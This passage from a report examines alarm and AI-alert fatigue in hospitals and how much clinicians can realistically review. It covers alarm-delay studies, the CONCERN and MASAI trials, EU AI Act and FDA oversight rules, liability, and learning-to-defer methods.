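A dip to 85% that lasts 20 seconds therefore doesn't sound the alarm, while a fall to 55% sounds it immediately. The hospital also relaxed the limits for breathing rate and extra heartbeats.

*Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024), the full study, reports that the median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the heart unit. News coverage in October 2026 also gave a fall from 60,000 alarms to 26,000, which is only 57%. The poster, which covers the same patient days before and just after the change, helps explain why the percentages differ so much.

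| Alarms per patient per day | Heart unit | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Median, all days | 5 to 0 (−100%) | 6 to 0 (−100%) |
| Median, days with at least one alarm | 15 to 4 (−73%) | 15 to 4 (−73%) |
| Mean | 25.7 to 8.7 (−66%) | 19.1 to 6.2 (−68%) |

A median describes the typical patient and ignores how extreme the others are. Suppose four children have 10 alarms a day each and a fifth has 100. If the delays cut the four to 2 alarms each and the fifth to 60, the median falls by 80%, but the total falls from 140 to 68, or only 51%. Nurses hear all the alarms, so the mean, which falls in proportion to the total, is the better guide to their load.

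This can't fully explain the 60,000 alarms. Even at the heart unit's higher average, the first month's 2,034 patient days would have produced only about 52,000, so the news figures probably include other kinds of alarm or cover a different period.

Yang and colleagues looked for missed events and found no increase in rapid response calls, emergency transfers or resuscitations in either unit. This is reassuring, but such events are rare. If a unit normally has 10 resuscitations a year and the delays caused two more, the total of 12 would look like normal year-to-year variation. The reduction in alarms lasted for two years. Nurses reported that they could respond to alarms better, but families did not report sleeping better.

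Philips' *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2026), a summary from a company that makes patient monitors, presents the study as evidence for smarter alarms. A second Philips summary (2026) describes another children's heart unit, where alarm notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day over three and a half years, with no increase in safety events. Besides using alarm delays, that unit improved electrode care, changed alarm limits and sent alarms to staff in stages, so nobody can tell how much the delays contributed.

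A hospital can get a similar effect by lowering the alarm limit. At the University of California, San Francisco, monitors sounded whenever a patient's oxygen fell below 92%, an average of 58 times per patient per day. The hospital reports in *Beyond the beeps* (Becker's Hospital Review) that 70% of these episodes never reached 88%, and that waiting for 88% delayed detection by only 11 seconds. It tried the lower limit on two units while tracking harm to patients. The 11-second delay can apply only to patients who fall below 88%. A patient who stays at 89% for hours would never set off the new alarm, and whether that is safe depends on the patient.

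Alarm delays suit some measurements better than others. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* uses past alarms to estimate the most each change could achieve.

| Alarm | Lower limit only | 10-second delay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen (90% to 88%) | −30% | −42% | −55% |
| Low blood pressure (80 to 75 mmHg) | −68% | −11% | −72% |
| Slow heart rate (40 to 35 beats a minute) | −8% | −55% | −97% |

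Slow-heart-rate alarms fell by 97%, but the researchers could not tell which of the silenced alarms would have become serious. They also cite a survey in which anaesthetists thought 48 beats a minute was a reasonable lower limit, well above the proposed 35.

Hospitals can test proposed alarm limits against past emergencies. Fierce Healthcare's *Data-driven parameters can help reduce alarm fatigue* describes earlier work at the Stanford hospital, in which researchers reviewed a year of rapid response calls and cardiac or respiratory arrests and checked the patients' heart and breathing rates before each event. Such a test can show, without putting anyone at risk, whether the new limits would have failed to trigger an alarm before an arrest that the old ones caught.

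This remedy can't be applied directly to most decision-support alerts. A dangerous drug combination, for example, is just as dangerous a minute later. But a predictive score changes as new readings arrive, so a hospital could require a sepsis score to stay above its threshold for two consecutive updates before alerting anyone. If the score updates every 15 minutes, this would remove brief false alarms but delay true ones by 15 minutes, far longer than any delay in the Stanford study.

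### Showing risk without interrupting

The best evidence that software can help patients without a pop-up comes from CONCERN, an early warning system developed at Columbia University. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change, and they check on that patient more often. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, describes how the system uses the way nurses document their work as a sign of this increased surveillance. Every hour, CONCERN updates a risk score that the whole team can see.

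Researchers tested CONCERN for a year across 60,893 admissions in 74 hospital units, which they randomly assigned to use the system or continue usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, a difference of 4 deaths per 1,000 patients.

Those percentages amount to a relative fall of 42%, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* gives 35.6%, presumably adjusted for differences between the groups. It also reports 11.2% shorter hospital stays.

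Deaths are a much better test than alert counts because they would also reflect failures such as clinicians ignoring the score, or the score staying low for patients who were dying. But the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with the same score delivered as a pop-up, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from avoiding interruptions. Its main outcomes concerned patients, not clinicians' workload.

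Some of the work moved to intensive care. Patients in the CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The trial's protocol had listed unplanned transfers among the outcomes the system was meant to reduce. The extra transfers may well have saved lives, but they need beds and staff. Liu, a physician commenting on the trial, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they install such a system.

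A display that doesn't interrupt clinicians helps only if they look at it, and they may look less often once it is familiar. CONCERN's score could also be misleading on a short-staffed ward. If overworked nurses check a worrying patient less often than they would like, the software has less evidence of their concern, and the score could stay low when the patient most needs attention.

### Filtering alerts with machine learning

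A machine-learning filter can also screen the alerts that rules generate, estimate how likely each one is to be useful for the particular patient, and hold back those that are unlikely to be. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, see promise in alerts that take account of the patient's circumstances. In one American study they include, kidney-related alerts tailored this way led to fewer inappropriate overrides than standard ones. They also warn of opaque algorithms that work less well for some groups of patients, and note that most research on AI decision support comes from single sites. For bedside monitors, van de Ruit (2025) explored in a master's thesis whether machine learning could identify the few alarms in children's intensive care that need action.

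Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 alerts a month, 100 of them important, and clinicians act on 50 of the important ones. A filter then holds back 9,000 alerts but lets through 95 of the important ones. Clinicians now see 1,000 alerts, and nearly one in ten is important, up from one in a hundred. If they pay more attention and act on 80 of the 95, patients are better off, even though the filter has hidden five important alerts.

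When a filter wrongly holds back an alert, nobody knows and no clinician has the chance to disagree, unlike when a doctor wrongly overrides an alert and the log at least records that she saw it. The hospital still has an oversight problem, but it now concerns the filter's decisions instead of the doctor's.

Clinicians' past clicks are the easiest training data to collect for an alert filter, but a filter trained on them will learn to hide whatever clinicians used to ignore. If it were trained on the clicks in Nanji's outpatient study, for example, it could hide kidney alerts as readily as allergy alerts, although reviewers thought most of the kidney overrides were wrong. Training the filter on expert judgements would be safer, but experts would have to review thousands of alerts.

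A hospital can check the filter by having experts review a random sample of the alerts it held back, but a small sample can easily miss important ones. If reviewers examine 300 of the 9,000 alerts hidden in a month and find nothing important, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% are important, which could still mean up to about 90 a month. If five of the 9,000 were important, a sample of 300 would miss all five about 85% of the time. To lower the limit to about nine a month, reviewers would have to examine 3,000 alerts without finding an important one, which would take 100 hours at two minutes per alert.

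Sampling unevenly makes more sense. If 400 of the hidden alerts concern potentially fatal doses or interactions, reviewers could read all 400 in about 13 hours and take a small sample of the rest. They could also check, after each serious drug reaction, whether the filter had hidden a relevant alert beforehand. This finds the errors that matter most, but only after a patient has been harmed.

Reviewers who know that the filter has already rejected every alert they see will expect to find no mistakes, and may check carelessly, as people tend to when looking for rare errors. Mixing in alerts that clinicians did receive, without marking which are which, would help keep reviewers careful.

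A language model could shorten alerts instead of hiding them. This might help the junior doctors who tired themselves out trying to interpret wordy messages. But a shortened alert can omit an important condition, such as "only if kidney function is poor", and the reader can't tell what is missing unless the original text is easy to open. An audit would have to compare the shortened alerts with the originals as well as count alerts.

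### Removing a human step

Most of these remedies try to make checking easier for clinicians who already have too much to check. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening instead used AI to reduce the amount of checking.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial of AI-supported screening there, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the standard two readings.

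ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports early results in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and the programme detected 29% more cancers. The reduced workload is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

Those figures could not show how many cancers the radiologists had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which they define as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Few studies of ways to reduce overload have measured missed cases so directly.

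| Result | AI-supported | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay (2026) and the other two rows from Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, so headlines about a 12% cut overstate the result. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did, which is enough for a remedy that removes nearly half the work.

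MASAI also avoids the worst problem of an alert filter, which is that nobody sees the alerts it hides by mistake. In MASAI, a radiologist still reads every mammogram, including those with low scores. She may read low-scoring scans less carefully, as the experiment with made-up ratings would suggest, but any cancers she missed for that reason would have turned up among the interval cancers.

Gommers, quoted by AJMC (2026), says the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads and free them for other tasks. That depends on having a step that AI can remove. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same software would have to replace the only reader or add to her work. Most checks in this report also rely on one person. For example, a doctor is normally the only person who reads a scribe's note, and nobody has tested whether she could safely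 skip notes that software rates as low-risk.

### The "AI Resident"

*From digital servitude to AI residents* (2026), an opinion article by Zhuang, Zhai and colleagues in *PLOS Digital Health*, proposes that AI do more of the work before it reaches the clinician. An agent would prepare packages of low-risk, routine work for a clinician to review, with links to the source of each piece of information. The article calls this agent an "AI Resident", after the junior doctors whose work senior colleagues check.

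The agent would have narrow limits on what it could do. People would monitor it and step in when needed rather than approve every step, and the software would slow them down at high-risk points so that they stopped to think. Routine work would then need less of their attention, leaving more for the decisions that need it, much as MASAI did with mammograms. The links could also make checking quicker by letting a doctor open the blood result behind a sentence instead of searching for it.

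The proposal is supported only by argument, with no test and no counts of alerts or missed errors. Much depends on who decides that a task is low-risk. Renewing a prescription is no longer routine if the patient's kidneys begin to fail, and an agent that overlooked the change would put the renewal among the tasks that get the least attention. Reviewing the packages also takes time. If an agent prepares 40 a day and a doctor needs two minutes to check each one, she will spend 80 minutes on them. She benefits only if the same work used to take longer and the hospital doesn't fill the saved time with more packages.

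## What do laws and guidance assume about a clinician's attention?

The EU AI Act's articles on human oversight and the main US guidance on decision-support software both depend on a clinician who can examine the software's output and reject it. They describe what she should know and be able to do, but neither requires a hospital to set aside those 80 minutes or limits how many outputs it can give her to review.

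### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, divides strict duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it and in medicine is usually a hospital. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices are high-risk because an independent body has to assess them before sale. These devices include software that reads scans and much decision support.

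The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

Making clinicians aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. In the chest X-ray research described earlier, clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A doctor who understands the bias may still not have three minutes to check a note. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, a provider can explain the bias in a manual, but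 the hospital decides how much time clinicians have.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include time, since reviewing an output properly takes time. But the article doesn't mention time, workload or staff numbers, and it leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources.

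This leaves nobody clearly responsible for the total load. A company that sells scan-reading software can find out how long a radiologist takes to check one scan, but it doesn't know how many other systems that radiologist oversees. The hospital knows or could find out, but neither article requires it to add up the work across systems.

The Act does allow for a time requirement. Article 14 lets the provider specify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out, and Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions required at least three minutes per scan, the hospital would presumably have to allow that much time. But a provider has little commercial reason to set such a minimum, because its product would look slower than a rival's.

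Article 14 specifies the number of reviewers for one use of AI, the remote identification of people from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border authorities. The article has no such rule for medical AI, and adding a second reviewer would double the work.

Neither article requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. Hospitals must monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. But a hospital can report only the errors that someone notices, so if its doctors unknowingly sign faulty outputs, its incident record will look as good as that of a hospital whose software makes no mistakes.

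These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems that the Act lists separately, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The duties may change again before then. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical-device rules the main framework, with the AI Act applying to devices only to a limited extent. Under the 2026 amendments, a feature that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer makes a device high-risk, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. A vendor might classify automatic drafting as a convenience or efficiency feature, although a draft that omits an allergy can do harm.

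### FDA's test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software. FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four criteria for the exemption. The software must not analyse images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, and it must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. Its developer must also intend the clinician to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

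FDA's examples of exempt software include drug-interaction warnings and preventive-care reminders, as long as clinicians can review the basis for them. Most alerts in the override studies were of these two kinds.

FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the advice. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA moved this test from the third criterion to the fourth but did not define "time-critical". FDA's examples give some idea of the boundary.

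| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease or stroke | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death in hospital from near real-time readings, to prompt immediate action |

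By the same reasoning, software that warns of sepsis within hours would probably be a device, so FDA would oversee it. That oversight may improve the software, but it won't give the clinician fewer patients or more time to check the warning.

FDA's test also considers how urgent a decision is, but not how many decisions a clinician has to make. Suppose six programs each give a doctor ten non-urgent recommendations a day, and she needs four minutes to review the basis of each recommendation. Each program would take 40 minutes of her day and could meet the criterion by itself, but all six together would take four hours.

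FDA's account of automation bias implies that the total number of recommendations a clinician must review matters. According to the guidance, the bias grows in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information. A doctor with ten minutes to review 20 routine recommendations is just as short of time.

FDA recommends that developers give a plain-language description of the algorithm, its data and the studies that tested it, so that clinicians can review the software's advice. It also recommends that the software flag missing patient information. FDA warns developers against "information overload" and advises them to put what matters most for the decision first. This is good advice, but even a well-organised explanation takes time to read.

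One of FDA's examples is a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports and briefly summarises the strength of each. FDA expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training" to assess those studies. The program can meet the criterion because the doctor could assess them, even if she never reads any.

In its guidance, FDA says developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the criterion, but it does not ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. The guidance is nonbinding, so developers can make independent review possible in another way.

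### Guidance from the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) warns about automation bias in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), its guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. CGTN Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports that WHO sees the bias as a risk for both patients and professionals, who may overlook errors or delegate decisions improperly. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on patients to notice what a hurried doctor misses. A patient who receives a confident, well-written reply may be even less likely to question it.

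WHO still favours human review. In June 2026, Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI* described a newer WHO paper on the use of AI in health policy. The WHO paper recommends points at which people must approve a decision before it goes ahead, and oversight panels that combine several kinds of expertise. These measures may work well for a policy team discussing one document, but they would be much harder to arrange for a doctor with 20 notes to sign before going home.

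### Alarms as the hospital's problem

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, makes hospitals responsible for managing bedside alarms. It introduced the requirement in two phases, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*. From January 2014, hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms. From January 2016, they also needed policies for managing them.

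The current alarm requirements are in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) notes that the new goals replaced the older safety goals without adding requirements. When a hospital decides which alarms matter most, it must consider the risk to patients if nobody responds and any past harm involving alarms. It must also consider whether each signal is needed or merely adds to alarm fatigue. Its written policies must cover suitable alarm settings, who can change them or switch an alarm off, and how staff monitor and respond to alarms.

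Under Article 14, the reviewer should bear automation bias in mind, whereas the Joint Commission expects the hospital to look for the causes of alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission's approach is better because a nurse's awareness that she may have alarm fatigue doesn't make the monitor more accurate.

The requirement doesn't set a maximum number of alarms. Hospitals must have policies, but they don't have to show that staff respond to the alarms that matter. A hospital could have excellent written policies while its nurses still hear hundreds of alarms a day.

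The alarm requirement doesn't mention AI. A hospital might decide that it covers a sepsis alert sent to a nurse's phone, but an AI-drafted note is clearly not an alarm. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI have released *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* to help hospitals introduce AI safely. Hospitals can set this guidance aside more easily than an accreditation requirement.

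Accreditation has also covered nurse staffing since January 2026. *‘Defining moment’ for nursing*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a nurse executive must oversee staffing policies and that a registered nurse must be on duty at all times. These rules concern care in general. A hospital could include the time nurses spend checking AI alerts in its staffing plans, but it would have to measure that time first.

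Hospitals could apply the alarm rules to AI outputs without waiting for a regulator. For each kind of output, they could record what would happen if nobody checked it properly, whether clinicians need it, and who may change its threshold or turn it off. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 after nurses complained. With a policy like this, a hospital could decide in advance who can pause alerts and how many alerts should prompt a pause.

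### Who is responsible for a missed error?

Critics of clinician oversight object to both the work and the responsibility it places on doctors. In the *BMJ*, Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. According to the article, the FDA, the EU and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them.

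Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can override a high-risk system, and FDA's fourth criterion requires that a clinician can review the basis of the software's advice, but neither requires anyone to check every output. This arguably strengthens the criticism, because a product can satisfy the rules by making review possible, while a doctor who had no time to do it may still be blamed.

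In a *JAMA Health Forum* article summarised by Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) argue that doctors often can't see how the software reached its recommendation, and that working out which advice to trust takes extra effort, which can add to burnout. They cite research in which people consistently saw doctors as more liable for harm involving AI than hospitals, vendors or regulators. That research measured opinions, so it doesn't show how courts would decide.

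Even so, a doctor who expects to be blamed may override the software less often than she should. Suppose an endocrinologist and an AI tool disagree about 20 thyroid nodules a year. The tool classifies them as suspicious, she thinks they are harmless, and she is right about 19. If she always defers to the tool, 19 patients have an unnecessary biopsy, whereas if she always trusts her own judgment, one patient's cancer is diagnosed later. Doctors can reasonably disagree about which is worse, but the delayed diagnosis is far more likely to lead to a lawsuit, so fear of liability pushes her towards the biopsies whatever she thinks is best for her patients.

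Patil and colleagues want hospitals to take on more of the burden. They suggest checklists for judging AI advice, practice on simulated patients, and data on when the advice has helped or failed. The data could save doctors effort by showing them where to concentrate, for example if a hospital found that its tool was usually wrong about one type of nodule. Checklists may add work, since one that takes a minute adds 20 minutes to the review of 20 outputs. Busy doctors may also come to tick the boxes as automatically as they dismiss alerts.

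Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter also stop short of rejecting human review. According to PSNet, they suggest ways to design AI systems that make people's watchfulness more effective.

### Why keep a human reviewer?

*Better together*, an article about fairness and human oversight under the AI Act, identifies three claims for human oversight in the research literature: people can reduce a system's errors and bias, they can be held accountable when software can't, and they can bring empathy and an understanding of individual circumstances. It concludes that the Act acknowledges these aims but only partly puts them into practice. All three claims apply to medicine, although the article isn't about it.

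A patient harmed by a wrong prescription needs a person who can explain what happened and put it right, and an algorithm can do neither. But holding a doctor responsible is fair only if she had a realistic chance to prevent the harm. If a hospital gives her time to check 10 notes but asks her to sign 20, it should share responsibility for the ones she didn't read.

Clinicians also have information that the software doesn't. In its guidance, FDA expects them to combine the software's recommendations with other information they are aware of. A program may recommend a standard treatment for a patient who told his doctor that morning that he wants no more hospital care. A more accurate model wouldn't solve this unless someone had entered the conversation in his record.

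Imperfect review can also prevent a lot of harm. In the simulation with faulty replies, doctors still caught about a third of the errors. At that rate, if an AI tool made 30 serious errors in 1,000 outputs, a doctor's review would spare about ten patients possible harm. Until a hospital knows how often a new tool fails on its own patients, removing the reviewer would be reckless unless something better replaced her.

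The benefit of review depends on whether it adds to other safeguards or replaces them. In this example, the tool makes 30 errors and the doctor catches a third of them, so 20 reach patients. Suppose the hospital relies on her to catch mistakes and so accepts a cheaper, less tested tool that makes 60 errors. If she still catches a third, 40 reach patients, more than the 30 that would have reached them from the better tool with no review. Her review makes up for the worse tool only if that tool makes fewer than 45 errors.

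## Why is there so little formal work on reviewers' limits?

The doctor in that example catches a third of the tool's errors no matter how many outputs she reviews. A real doctor would surely catch a smaller share if her hospital doubled that number, but hardly anyone has measured how much smaller. A few machine-learning researchers have begun to model experts whose accuracy falls as they work, but so far they have tested these models only on simulated experts.

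### What is missing

Gong and colleagues cite a 2024 systematic review of AI in medical imaging that found only three studies of clinicians' workload. None of the three looked separately at changes in cognitive workload, an absence the review called remarkable. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that radiology accounts for 78% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared, so one would expect such studies in imaging more than in any other field.

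*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use but does not name it, and searches in late 2026 did not find the original. According to Yesil, nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch.

Even if the count is right, it doesn't justify the headline, because a hospital may have had an arrangement that the study didn't mention. "Formal mechanisms" for oversight could also mean a committee that collects clinicians' complaints. In that case, doctors at a hospital without such a committee may still have checked every output, but nobody collected what they noticed.

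Hospitals do more monitoring than Yesil's figure suggests. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those did not continuously check for drift, a gradual change in the software's performance as patients or practices change. Even a hospital that tracked drift perfectly would learn nothing from it about the people who check the software's output.

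*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. When the systems went live, paperwork on data protection and purchasing was fairly complete, but staff preparation, local testing and rules for when to stop using the software were less complete. Two deployments are too few to generalise from, and the researchers did not test whether different assessors would have given them similar scores.

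At least one project has kept up its oversight. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system inside the electronic health record whose developers fix the problems that monitoring finds, then measure the effect of each fix in a controlled experiment. This is a good way to improve an AI tool, but it too addresses the tool's mistakes rather than the reviewer's.

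Some developers have concluded, without measuring how much clinicians can review, that full review is impractical. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations that patients had with an AI coach between therapy sessions. It warns that having clinicians review every message would be impractical and could cause errors through "review fatigue", and that occasional, unplanned review would probably miss important failures. The first warning is plausible, since at one minute per conversation, one person would need about 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work, to read all 350,000. But that calculation shows only that one person can't read everything, and a clinic still has to decide how many conversations a clinician can read well in an afternoon.

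Experts on clinical AI know about the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, have too little time to question outputs or receive too many of them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists how to measure alert fatigue and over-reliance among the questions for future research. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for evidence about clinical AI after the development stage, so monitoring in general is hardly neglected. But searches in late 2026 found no study that gave working clinicians different numbers of AI outputs to check and counted the errors they missed.

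### Likely causes

Five explanations seem plausible. There is direct evidence that the conditions described in the first three exist, but nobody has tested whether they explain the lack of formal work. The last two are largely inferred.

Researchers have no agreed measure of reviewers' limits. Ray and colleagues found only one working definition of alert fatigue in 22 reviews. Agreed measures are also lacking for AI in general. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in use. The report identified a particular shortage of research on how people and AI interact. It also noted that usage data don't reliably show what a user intended, which is a known problem with override logs too.

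Researchers have lost a lot of data because studies lack a common measure. Gong and colleagues could not use one AI scribe rollout in their review because its main outcomes did not include a validated measure of workload or burnout. The rollout reached more than 3,000 clinicians, more than all 21 studies in the review combined.

Many trials also measure only accuracy or time saved. TechTarget reports that researchers examined all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared through its usual 510(k) route by early December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, and those trials focused mainly on accuracy. Only three devices had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The researchers searched published papers and the trial links in FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some trials, but probably not hundreds.

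An accuracy trial doesn't need a reviewer, because it only compares the software's answers with the correct ones. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial introducing a collection of papers, notes that most of them did not reach prospective trials or shadow testing (also called silent deployment). Tests on old records can't show whether clinicians will use a prediction or notice when it is wrong.

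Studies of AI scribes tend to observe reviewers without counting errors. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance* cites a trial plan that covered 20 clinicians and 8,527 patient visits. The researchers measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. Device trials tend to count errors but don't include a reviewer. Finding a reviewer's limit requires observing reviewers and counting errors in the same study.

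Regulation and money probably discourage formal work on reviewers' limits. Under 510(k), a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but it doesn't have to show that clinicians can oversee it. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, and we can fairly safely infer that few of them want to pay for a study of when doctors stop catching their products' mistakes.

The third cause is that studies are short. According to Gong and colleagues, researchers studying AI scribes rarely follow clinicians for more than three months. At UCLA, doctors' responses to the depression alert fell gradually over many months after competing reminders doubled. A three-month study could have missed most of that decline.

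Simulations are even shorter. Vedadi and colleagues designed their system so that the reviewing doctor doesn't have to be available while the AI interviews the patient. In practice, she could review the queue when she is fresh, or she could end up with 30 cases at the end of a long clinic. A simulation with 60 scenarios can measure the quality of her decisions and how long they take, but it can't show which of these would happen.

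A plausible fourth cause is that vendors hold the logs, though there is little direct evidence for this. To measure a radiologist's total load, researchers would need records of every output she received and how she responded, and those records may sit in several companies' systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a radiology example in which data have to flow from the imaging system, the health record and the AI vendor's platform. It lists incomplete logging and summaries that hide clinically important errors among the ways this can fail. Gauci also notes that developers and the organisations that use their systems hold different information. Neither source shows that a vendor refused to share logs with researchers, so the logs may just be incomplete or scattered.

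The fifth possible cause is that people who study alerts, human factors and machine learning belong to separate research communities. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an opinion article, argues that engineers build diagnostic AI and statisticians evaluate it, while the clinicians who have to use it are routinely absent from development. This appears to conflict with Yesil's report that nearly all of the 12 projects had involved doctors before launch. The two claims may concern different kinds of projects, or the doctors may have advised on medical questions without anyone asking how much they could review.

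Recent machine-learning papers cite research on fatigue and vigilance, but the fields use different words for similar things. Researchers who study alerts count overrides, psychologists measure vigilance, and machine-learning researchers report "coverage", the share of cases that software handles alone. Someone who searches for one of these terms could easily miss work on the others.

### Learning to defer

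The most developed formal work on dividing cases between people and software is called learning to defer. The software learns both to answer cases and to decide when to pass one to a human expert. Since the 1950s, computer scientists have studied programs that can decline to answer. Madras and colleagues added the expert in 2018, so that the software could account for what that person does well or badly. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag provided a training method whose best solution is also the best rule for dividing the cases.

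The software is trying to minimise this quantity, averaged over all cases:

loss = (1 − r) × [software wrong] + r × [expert wrong]

Here r is 1 if the software passes the case to the expert and 0 if it answers by itself. Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so every wrong final answer counts as one error, whether the software or the expert gave it. The best rule is therefore to pass a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the software to be right about it.

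For example, if the software's confidence in its reading of a scan is 80% and the radiologist gets 90% of such scans right, she should read it. If the software's confidence is 95%, it should read the scan alone. Because the choice depends on how the two compare, the software may still be the better choice when its confidence is low, if radiologists also find the scan very hard.

In the early versions, the radiologist's 90% depends on the scan but not on her fatigue or workload, so it is the same for her first scan of the day and her hundredth, and for a quiet morning and a night on call. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, say that most earlier methods ignore the messiness of human experts and would work just as well if the "expert" were another computer program.

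Later researchers limited how much work the software could pass on. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), by Alves and colleagues, applies such limits where there are several experts and some mistakes are worse than others. A workload limit changes the decision because the software can no longer pass on every case the expert would handle better. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of cases and has time for only one of two. The software is 60% likely to be right about the first case and 85% about the second. It should give her the first, where she raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, and answer the second itself, where she would raise it by only 5.

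A cap on numbers is much better than assuming unlimited time, but it represents fatigue crudely. If the cap is 50 scans a day and nothing else changes, the reader is as accurate on the 50th scan as on the first, and any further scans go unread. Without evidence on when accuracy starts to fall, a hospital would probably base the cap on the staff rota.

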